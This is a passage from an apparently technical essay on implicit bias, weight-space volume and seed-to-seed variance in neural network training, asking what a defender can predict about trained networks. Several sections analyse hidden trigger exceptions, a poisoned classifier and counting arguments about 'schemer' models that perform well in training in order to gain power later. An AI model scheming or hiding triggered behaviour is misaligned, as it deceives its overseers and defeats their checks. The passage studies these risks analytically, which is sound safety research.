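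When each network is rescaled to output 1 on both examples, the squared weights sum to 3.9 in the network with two working neurons and 8 in the network with one. Both solutions are stationary points, but the first has about twice the margin. On the new input (1, 0), the first network outputs 0.94 and the second outputs approximately zero.

Some of the many stationary points differ only in the order of their neurons. Few differ only by rescaling, because for a given function the total weight is smallest when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. Others compute different functions, and the seed partly determines which one training approaches. Knowing that a trained network is near a stationary point therefore narrows the trained distribution but doesn't determine which function the network computes.

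The choice of optimiser still matters in deep networks. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the stationary-point result to a family of methods that includes sign descent, each with its own way of measuring the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) does the same for Adam without ε and for idealised Muon. The proof needs a smooth activation function and a decaying learning rate, and assumes that the weights settle into a direction. Gronich and Vardi also trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with ten seeds per method. On average, methods based on gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and Signum the largest max-norm margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin, as the theory predicts. The pattern also held for ordinary ReLU, which the theorem does not cover.

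### When the bias helps the attacker

Standard results in learning theory show that linear classifiers with large margins tend to do well on new data, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. In a linear classifier, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, so a larger margin also means that an attacker must change that example more to alter its label. But in a deep network, the margin problem minimises the length of the weights, and short weights don't guarantee that inputs lie far from the boundary.

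Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the two can conflict. One of their examples has d training points in d dimensions. Point number i has √d in position i and zeros elsewhere, and half of the points are positive. A network with one hidden neuron per point can classify them in two ways:

- In the robust network, every neuron has a negative bias and switches on only near its own point. Changing a label takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2.
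- In the other network, the biases are zero and the incoming weights are half as large, so the margin is larger. Each point now lies exactly on the threshold of all the other neurons. A small step can switch on every neuron for the opposite label, and although each contributes very little, together they outvote the correct one. A perturbation of length 2.83 is enough, whatever the value of d.

With d = 10,000, the training points have length 100, and the perturbations needed are at least 50 for the robust network and 2.83 for the other.

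The general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width. It assumes that the inputs all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another, that both labels are reasonably common, and that the number of examples m satisfies

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

where p is the largest overlap |xᵢ · xⱼ| between two different examples. Under these conditions a robust network exists, provided it has at least m hidden neurons, yet at every stationary point of the margin problem a perturbation whose length is at most of order √(d/m) changes the label of any training example. If the examples are almost perpendicular and m is proportional to d, that length does not grow with d at all.

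The perturbation is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of ±1. It depends only on the training data, so an attacker who has the data can compute it without seeing the weights. The theorem shows that it works on every network that gradient flow can approach, from any seed for which gradient flow fits the data. A defender therefore can't detect the attack by comparing two runs, because both networks would give the same wrong answer, and drawing a typical network doesn't help either.

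Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness in experiments with far more examples than the theorem covers, up to m = d^1.5, using five seeds per setting. At least 92% of the training points lay on or near the margin, and one small perturbation changed the labels the network assigned to all of them. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

This result concerns only perturbations of training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a version for new inputs that allows arbitrarily large training sets. Their data comes from k round Gaussian clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and point in nearly perpendicular directions, and the spread of each cluster is at most 1. The number of training examples must be at least roughly proportional to k. With high probability over the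 training data, every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow approaches has a small error rate on new examples. But perturbations much shorter than √d can change its answers, even though another network that fits the data withstands any perturbation shorter than some constant fraction of √d.

For two clusters with perpendicular centres and σ = 1, the exact condition on the clusters holds only if the inputs have at least about 1.4 million dimensions. For very tight clusters, with σ = 1/√d, about 550 dimensions are enough.

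One explanation for this weakness is that when several clusters share a label, gradient descent can train a neuron to respond to the average of their centres instead of to one centre. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses this process in two-layer ReLU networks and points out that small perturbations more easily cause errors in a network built from such averages.

Lyu and Li found that continued training of image classifiers increased both the margin and the distance from images to the decision boundary. This is consistent with these theorems, because a network can improve in this way and still end up far less robust than the best network that fits the data. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, show that the choice of optimiser or architecture can also significantly affect robustness, even when the training objective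 includes adversarial perturbations. Gronich and Vardi leave open what the biases of Adam and Muon mean for robustness.

### How far this is from language-model training

Language models violate almost every assumption in these proofs. They have many layers, and their normalisation layers alone make them non-homogeneous. The same text can continue in several ways, so a model can't drive its training loss to zero, and the argument about ever-growing weights doesn't apply. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. For AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, Gronich and Vardi cite a different kind of result, which is that training, if it converges, reaches a stationary point of the loss subject to a limit on the largest weight. The attack also has no direct counterpart, because an attacker can't move a word by a small distance the way they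 can alter a pixel. The non-robustness theorems are therefore best read as a warning about implicit bias in general, and they give no estimate of how easily someone could fool a language model.

The basic theorem does apply to linear probes, which researchers often attach to language models. A linear probe is a logistic regression trained on a model's internal activations, for example to detect whether a statement is false, while the model's weights stay fixed. If the probe has more inputs than training examples, the data is usually separable, and gradient descent without weight decay moves the probe towards the maximum-margin separator from any seed. Sign descent or Adam can produce a probe that fits the same examples equally well but, as with the input (3, −2), gives the opposite answer on an activation unlike any in the training set.

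## Which functions fill most of weight space

### Volume and the posterior

In the earlier example with one training point, (1, 2), labelled positive, gradient descent eventually labels the input (3, −2) negative, while sign descent labels it positive. Random guessing can also solve the training task, by drawing both weights from a bell curve centred on zero until a pair labels (1, 2) positive. Of the pairs found this way, about 54% label (3, −2) negative and 46% label it positive. These percentages depend only on how much of weight space gives each answer.

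The volume of a function f, written P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f. Researchers usually draw the weights from the distribution that supplies a run's starting weights, so P(f) is also the chance that a network computes f before any training. For a training set S, let P(S) be the total volume of all the functions that fit S. The Bayesian posterior is then

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

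In the example, the functions that label (1, 2) positive have a total volume of 0.5. The one that also labels (3, −2) negative has a volume of 0.27, which is 54% of that total.

Drawing random starting weights until a draw fits the training data would produce exactly the posterior. This would take 1/P(S) attempts on average, where P(S) is the probability that a single draw fits. The posterior therefore reflects the architecture and the distribution of starting weights, whereas implicit bias, such as the tendency towards a maximum margin, comes from the optimiser. If training produced functions with roughly their posterior probabilities, a defender could describe the trained distribution without analysing the optimiser.

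In the experiments below, a "function" is usually a list of labels on a fixed, finite set of inputs. Two networks that assign the same labels to that set count as computing the same function, even if they differ on other inputs.

### A bias towards simple functions

Volumes differ enormously. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They drew up to 10 billion sets of random weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had equal volumes, no function would have been likely to appear twice. In fact some appeared very often, and the function ranked r by frequency had a probability close to

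1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸)

This pattern is known as Zipf's law. Under it, the most common function fills about 1% of weight space and the rarest fills a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, a range of roughly 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10 billion can directly cover only about ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest of the range is extrapolation.

The common functions were simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could shorten their lists of 128 outputs considerably. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

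P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b are constants that depend on the architecture. A computer that runs random 30-bit programs illustrates the intuition. If 10 of the bits are enough to fix a function, the other 20 can take any values, so 2²⁰ programs compute it, while only one program computes a function that needs all 30 bits. Weights that a function doesn't need act much like the spare bits. The bound implies that any strong bias in a network will favour simple functions, but it does not prove that the network is biased.

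This helps a network generalise only if the true function is simple too. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on complex target functions, it did badly on inputs it had not seen.

They also derive a guarantee about errors. Let ε be the error rate on new inputs, averaged over the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

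If m is 10,000, P(S) is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and δ is 0.01, then ε is at most about 9.6%. Data that simple functions can fit has a larger P(S), which makes the bound tighter. But the bound limits only the average error over ordinary inputs, and failing on one input in a billion would hardly change that average. Applying the bound to trained networks also requires assuming that training samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data perfectly.

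Simple functions also need not fill most of weight space, even if there is a bias towards them. Under Zipf's law, each doubling of rank adds the same total volume, here 1/128 of weight space. The 2⁶⁴ most common functions therefore fill half of weight space. If the law holds for the rarer functions too, half of all random draws give a function with a volume below 10⁻²¹.

### Does training follow the posterior?

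Testing this takes many runs. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per setting, each from new random starting weights, and recorded which function each one reached. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Each run used 10,000 training images and stopped as soon as the network classified all of them correctly. The researchers defined a function as the network's labels for 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions.

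Guessing weights until a network fits 10,000 images is hopeless, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a formula that describes random networks exactly when their layers are infinitely wide. They then compared a million draws from it with a million training runs:

- A few tens of functions made up 90% of both distributions, and they were the same functions.
- The two probabilities of a common function usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a posterior probability of only 10⁻³⁰.
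- The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96% of the posterior draws and 97.70% of the training runs.
- The average error on the test images was 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for training.

The match was looser but still clear for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for other optimisers, including Adam. The infinite-width theory of gradient descent matched the training runs less closely than the posterior did, even though it is a model of training. The functions it produced covered only 65.8% of the training runs in the main experiment.

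The proposed explanation relies on each function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. Training may enlarge some basins and shrink others, perhaps by factors of ten or a hundred. If the functions' volumes in weight space differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, these changes barely affect which functions training commonly reaches.

This predicts a poorer match when volumes differ less, which is what Mingard and colleagues found when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the posterior draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. The average test error was 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for training. Training settings also affected the error. With Adam and the usual classification loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling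 the learning rate brought it back to 2.14%. The posterior has no batch size or learning rate, so it can't predict either change.

For a defender, the mismatch in rare functions matters more than the match in common ones. In the main experiment, 2.3% of training runs ended at functions that never appeared in a million posterior draws. An average-case argument with an allowed failure rate of one in a thousand depends on accurate probabilities for such rare functions.

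The test set of 100 images is also too small to reveal hidden behaviour. A network with a trigger counts as the same function as one without it unless the trigger is among those images. Enlarging the test set doesn't solve this, because doubling its size roughly squares the number of runs needed.

### Guessing instead of training

If a task is easy enough, networks can learn it without an optimiser. One method that Chiang and colleagues used in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), called "Guess & Check", draws random weights until the training loss falls below a threshold. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) report in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that the resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent, at least on the very simple tasks tested.

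Peleg and Hein found more mixed evidence in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), which compared randomly drawn networks that fit small training sets with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, at various widths and depths. Trained networks generalised better when they were wider, but random ones did not, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Deeper networks generalised worse under both methods, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. The posterior may therefore explain why networks generalise at all but not why some trained networks generalise better than others, especially when they differ in size.

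### The volume around one trained network

Finding a language model's weights by guessing is impossible, but one can estimate how much of the weight space around a trained network gives nearly the same outputs. Scherlis and Belrose define the local volume of a trained network as the probability that randomly drawn starting weights land in a region around it where the outputs stay almost the same. They start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the outputs have changed by 0.01 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions), averaged over a sample of inputs. If r is the distance travelled and N is the number of weights, the ordinary volume of the region is proportional to the average of rᴺ over all directions. They then correct for the starting weights being drawn from a bell curve.

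With millions of weights, a few rare directions with slightly larger r dominate this average, and a sample almost always misses them. The simple estimate is therefore almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small, though it is correct on average. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by favouring directions in which the loss is flat, which they identify from the running averages that Adam already stores. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so they treat larger results as more accurate, but they don't know how close their best estimates are to the truth.

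The estimate for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, is one in 10^360,000,000. The model's local volume fell during training, which fits the idea that a network needs more exact weights as it learns more.

They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They trained one, the "poisoned" network, to fit the training images but do badly on a separate set. At the end of training, it had a smaller local volume than the normal classifier. This was true even when they measured changes in output only on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, so a small volume is a sign of poor generalisation only when the networks have learned roughly equally well.

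Scherlis and Belrose call the claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false" for real networks. For example, if a quadratic loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 2 in another, the posterior's variances in the two directions differ by a factor of about 2 with plenty of data. Gradient descent shrinks the variance in the steeper direction exponentially faster, so by time t = 3 the variances differ by a factor of about 400. They find it more plausible that training reaches each low-loss region with probability proportional to its volume, but distributes networks within the region differently from the posterior. Their measurements are consistent with this weaker claim but don't test it directly, since that would require many training runs.

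### Singular learning theory

So far, this section has treated a function as either fitting the data or not. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes the balance between accuracy and volume in the posterior. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI alignment. In this version, the posterior density of weights w after n examples is proportional to φ(w) exp(−n ℓₙ(w)), where φ is the distribution of starting weights and ℓₙ is the average loss. Integrating this quantity over a region U gives Z(U), which is proportional to the region's share of the posterior.

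The free energy of the region is −log Z(U), so regions with low free energy dominate. Let u be the best solution in the region. For large n, under some technical conditions,

−log Z(U) ≈ n ℓₙ(u) + λ log n

The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of weights that do about as well as u shrinks as the number of examples n grows. With n examples, these are the weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and their volume shrinks in proportion to (1/n)^λ. The negative logarithm of (1/n)^λ is λ log n.

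In the toy model with loss ½(a + b − 1)², the good weights form a strip along a line. The strip's width is proportional to 1/√n and its length does not depend on n, so λ is ½. If the loss rose in both directions, the good weights would form an ellipse with area proportional to 1/n, and λ would be 1. In general, λ is half the number of weights when the loss curves upwards in every direction, and smaller when some weights are redundant. A lower λ indicates a simpler solution.

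A simple but slightly inaccurate solution can therefore beat an accurate, complex one until there is enough data. Let Δℓ be the extra loss of the simple solution and Δλ the extra learning coefficient of the complex one. The posterior favours the simple solution as long as

n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

If Δλ is 100 and Δℓ is 0.001, the simple solution is favoured until there are about 1.4 million examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution might be a shortcut that matches human intentions on most training inputs but doesn't fully capture those intentions. In that case, training could produce the wrong behaviour even if the data specified the right behaviour perfectly.

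The formula describes the posterior, not gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which the two behaved similarly. Small transformers learning a regression task first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher λ and a lower loss. Training for longer had much the same effect as adding data does in the formula. It is unknown whether this holds for large language models.

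### Many rare exceptions

How common hidden exceptions are depends on both the number of possible exceptions and the volume of each function that has one. An exception makes a function more complex and so gives it a smaller volume, but a defender can't conclude from this alone that hidden exceptions are rare.

Suppose that each input contains a 20-bit code, and that a function g behaves well on all of them. For each of the 2²⁰ codes, about a million, there is another function that behaves like g except when that code appears. Specifying the code takes 20 bits, which costs a factor of 2⁻²⁰ in volume. The machinery for noticing the code and responding to it costs a further factor c. Each such function therefore has volume

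c · 2⁻²⁰ · P(g)

There are 2²⁰ such functions, so together they have volume c · P(g), and the factor of 2⁻²⁰ for specifying the trigger cancels. If c is 1, a draw from this group of functions is as likely to have an exception as not, even though the chance of any particular trigger is about one in two million. Training data hardly changes these odds, since 10,000 examples with different codes would rule out fewer than 1% of the triggers.

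A function can also have several exceptions. If each one lowers the function's probability by the same factor, the probability of having none is close to e⁻ᶜ, which is 37% for c = 1 and 99.9% for c = 0.001. The result therefore depends on how much the shared machinery lowers the probability, not on how improbable any particular trigger is.

The exact strength of the simplicity bias matters just as much. In the bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues, 20 extra bits of complexity multiply the limit on a function's volume by 2^(−20a). With a = 1.5, the exceptions have a total volume of c/1,024 times that of g, and with a = 0.5 it is 1,024c times. Zipf's law corresponds to a value of a near 1, where the larger number of exceptions offsets the smaller volume of each, provided that each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions.

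None of the measurements above can determine c. The runs of Mingard and colleagues can't distinguish two networks that differ only on inputs outside the 100 test images. The learning coefficient depends on the loss, and behaviour on inputs absent from the data doesn't affect the loss. A 20-bit trigger would change the local volume by six orders of magnitude, but Scherlis and Belrose's estimates for image classifiers run to millions of orders of magnitude and may be wrong by a large part of that.

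If exceptions arose this way, two networks would share a trigger only about once in a million. Comparing separate runs would then catch most triggers, unless many networks responded to the same cue, such as a sign that training was over.

### Counting arguments for scheming

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about deceptive AI. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) set out a counting argument for expecting "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, close to whatever training rewards, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning high reward now helps it pursue that goal later. More kinds of schemer than non-schemer therefore do well in training, which seems to make a schemer the more likely result.

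Carlsmith does not accept that last step as it stands, because training might favour one class over the other. In a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat it. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer justify taking the possibility seriously unless there is some reason training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models capable of it and trained with the standard methods of the time, and called the number a gut estimate.

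Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody. A network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples could give any answer to each of the other 99,999,008 problems. Almost all functions that fit the examples get nearly everything else wrong, so by the same reasoning networks should never learn to add, yet in practice they do generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that treating all possibilities as equally likely is a mistake, and they put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

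The parody refutes a count that gives every function equal weight, but not a count of weight settings. In Mingard and colleagues' main experiment, only about one labelling in 10²⁵ made three or fewer errors on the test images, but such labellings dominated the posterior because their volumes in weight space were so large. Several replies to the essay point out that simpler functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. One critic of these replies asks what counting still adds once simplicity determines how much each function counts.

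The trigger example suggests an answer. Suppose that the intended goal takes b bits to specify, and that scheming takes s bits of extra machinery. Non-schemers then have a volume proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. A schemer with a particular k-bit goal has a volume proportional to 2^(−s−k), but there are 2ᵏ such goals, so together they have 2⁻ˢ. The ratio of schemers to non-schemers is

2^(b − s)

Counting removes the penalty for the schemer's goal but not for scheming itself. Most of the other arguments in the dispute can then be read as claims about b or s.

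Carlsmith gives a reason to think b is small. If a model with a trillion weights devotes 1% of its capacity to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up only a millionth of the model. Any capable model must also have a concept of what training rewards, so pursuing it may require little more than a pointer to that concept.

Belrose and Pope give reasons to think s is large. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at long chains of strategic reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. One reply is that a powerful model can already plan and deceive, so it has most of the machinery that scheming needs, though deception still takes extra computation because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

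Neither side derived its probability from this formula. Under the formula, a 25% chance of scheming corresponds to s exceeding b by about 1.6 bits, and a 0.1% chance to about 10 bits. The two estimates differ by only about 8 bits, and no existing method can measure the volume of a large model that precisely.

The formula also assumes that a model has a separate place for its goal, which any k-bit description could fill. Belrose and Pope reject this, arguing that a network learns many context-dependent habits and that a "goal" is people's summary of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, there may be no large set of interchangeable goals to count.

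Another objection is that the answer depends on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint. Counting goals, functions or weight settings can likewise give different probabilities of scheming. The essay still treats such counts as some evidence, but as weaker evidence the further they are from how developers train models.

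For a fully specified training set-up, the paradox has a solution in principle. The seed is random in a known way, so scheming has a definite probability under the trained distribution. Volume is a substitute for that distribution, and the more closely training follows the posterior, the better a substitute it is. In the discussion below the 2026 essay, its author offers an analogy from biology. Very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily.

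Training can select against unwanted goals in a similar way. One comment on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a video game agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a few per cent of training levels corrected this, although many other strategies also fitted the new data. But that agent was far too simple to scheme, and a schemer would have collected the coin in every training level anyway.

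Carlsmith also describes routes to scheming that don't rely on counting finished models. For example, a model might acquire a long-term goal early in training and begin to scheme once it understands that it is being trained. It would then earn high reward, so training would do little to change the goal. Whether this happens depends on the order in which training produces goals and abilities, and the posterior contains no information about that order.

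## How runs differ when only the seed changes

Networks trained with the same set-up but different seeds usually get almost the same score on ordinary test data, although they make different mistakes. On unusual inputs, which a defender most needs to know about, even their scores can differ widely.

### Small language models on ordinary text

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined how stable language-model training is by adding nine new runs to an existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All ten runs at a given size used the same English text, but each had different starting weights and a different data order.

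Accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests varied little between runs of the same size. On four of those tests this is uninformative, because every model was only guessing. Agreement on individual answers was weaker. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the fraction of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the fraction on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa between each run and the original settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and both models pick all four equally often, pₑ is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means the models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

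Agreement between runs, measured by kappa, was higher, about 0.7, early in training, when accuracy had just begun to rise. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models at first tended to give the same wrong answers. High agreement is therefore not evidence that the answers are correct.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both trained models with 410 million weights and finished with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. They were also the only runs in which the training loss suddenly spiked. Statistics of their weights departed from the usual pattern long before their test scores fell. A developer could have made little use of this, because predicting a run's final accuracy from these statistics required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

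Gender bias scores also varied a lot between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues attributed this to small or poorly made tests, which can make runs look more different than they are.

Fehlauer and colleagues took five of the ten runs at each size and compared their complete predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word). For models that predict with probabilities p and q in the same context, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

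KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s)), summed over all possible next tokens s

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. Averaged over pairs of runs and 4,662 tokens of held-out text, it went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all models gave every token roughly the same probability, and the divergence barely changed.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models learned how common each token is, and the divergence fell sharply.
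3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they began to use the context, and the divergence rose sharply.
4. After that, it slowly fell again.

The models' predictions improved throughout, including in the third phase, when the runs became less alike. At step 256 their predictions were similar mainly because all the models predicted common words regardless of context.

In the last phase, runs of larger models became similar again faster than runs of smaller ones, even though the sample at the largest size included one of the two outlier runs. Runs of the smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started. The runs agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, they finished further apart than they had been before training. The trend with size is good news for a defender who hopes to compare runs, but a hidden trigger is more likely to resemble the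 rare tokens than the common ones.

### Lucky seeds in image classification

Image classifiers train quickly, so researchers can repeat the training thousands of times. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained 10,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers would consider a gap of that size a significant improvement, and that they commonly report a single run. When he further trained three networks already trained on large image collections, using 50 seeds for each, the gap between the best and worst runs was about 0.4 points.

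When one run scores higher than others that differ only in their seed, it may have produced a better network, or its mistakes may happen to fall outside the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) separated these explanations by training 60,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers and splitting the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely due to chance.

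The mistakes were close to independent. In one pair of test images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the measured figure was 21.83%. Suppose that a fraction εᵢ of runs get image i wrong. With independent errors, the variance of accuracy on n test images is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The small excess comes from real differences in quality between runs. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the standard deviation of accuracy would be only 0.033 points.

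One run's accuracy on ordinary images is a very good guide to another's, but its answer on a particular image is a less reliable guide to the other run's answer. Jordan also cites a finding that two runs disagree on about as many test images as either gets wrong, so a defender could estimate the error rate from how often the runs disagree, without knowing the correct labels.

Jordan found two exceptions. The first was training the larger version of BERT further on a small language task, which was unstable. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. The second was testing on data unlike the training set. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

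### Whether training erases the starting weights

In logistic regression, the influence of the starting weights fades as the trained weights grow. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in CIFAR-10 classifiers by multiplying the random starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten seeds for each factor.

With plain stochastic gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128, the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training images whatever the scale of their starting weights, but their test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap. It shrank to between 4 and 5 points with Adam, AdamW or Muon, and disappeared with a well-tuned version of stochastic gradient descent.

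Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes matters less than the accumulated effect of weight decay and gradient noise. They measure accumulated weight decay by λ Σ ηₖ and accumulated gradient noise by (1/B) Σ ηₖ², where λ is the strength of the weight decay, ηₖ is the learning rate at step k and B is the batch size. A low learning rate keeps both sums small even in a long run.

This experiment varied the size of the starting weights, not the seed. The networks rescale their internal activations for each batch, so the size of most weights has little effect on the function a network computes before training. It mainly affects how much each update changes the weights' direction. The results may therefore have more to do with the effective learning rate than with any lasting effect of the initial function. Jordan's classifiers had nearly the same architecture and a training recipe much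 like the well-tuned one, but they made different mistakes from seed to seed. A training recipe can evidently remove the effect of the starting scale on accuracy without making the predictions of separate runs agree.

### The same test score, different behaviour

Runs differ much more when the test inputs distinguish between rules that fit the training data equally well. For example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took one trained copy of BERT and fine-tuned it (trained it further) in 100 separate runs on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added output layer.

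On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This usually works on the standard data, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

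The spread came mostly from one of HANS's six main categories of example. On the other five, the networks were reasonably consistent, and someone who had tested only those would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work which found that the networks that relied on the shortcut and those that did not lay in separate low-loss regions. The next section examines this kind of separation.

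D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training set-up is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The usual test then doesn't separate these networks, and something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines which one the developer gets.

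D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the data itself causes. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and one classifier learned to rely on the marks. Because the marks help predict the labels, training rewards every network that uses them, whatever its seed. In an underspecified set-up, the data doesn't determine which features a network uses, so different runs may use different ones. Comparing runs can therefore reveal underspecification, but not failures like the reliance on ink marks.

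"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports a test on 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet with different seeds. The test also included 30 fine-tuning runs on ImageNet of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. Both groups were tested on artificially damaged photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

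| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in ResNet-50's scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones, and its score on one kind of damage was a poor predictor of its score on another. The larger network was far more accurate throughout, but its runs still varied.

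The same experiment shows that using disagreement between runs as a warning would miss many errors. On ObjectNet, two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on about 50.9% of the images, so they agreed on about 49.1%. Each was right on only about 25.9%, so they could have agreed on the right answer for at most that share of the images. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

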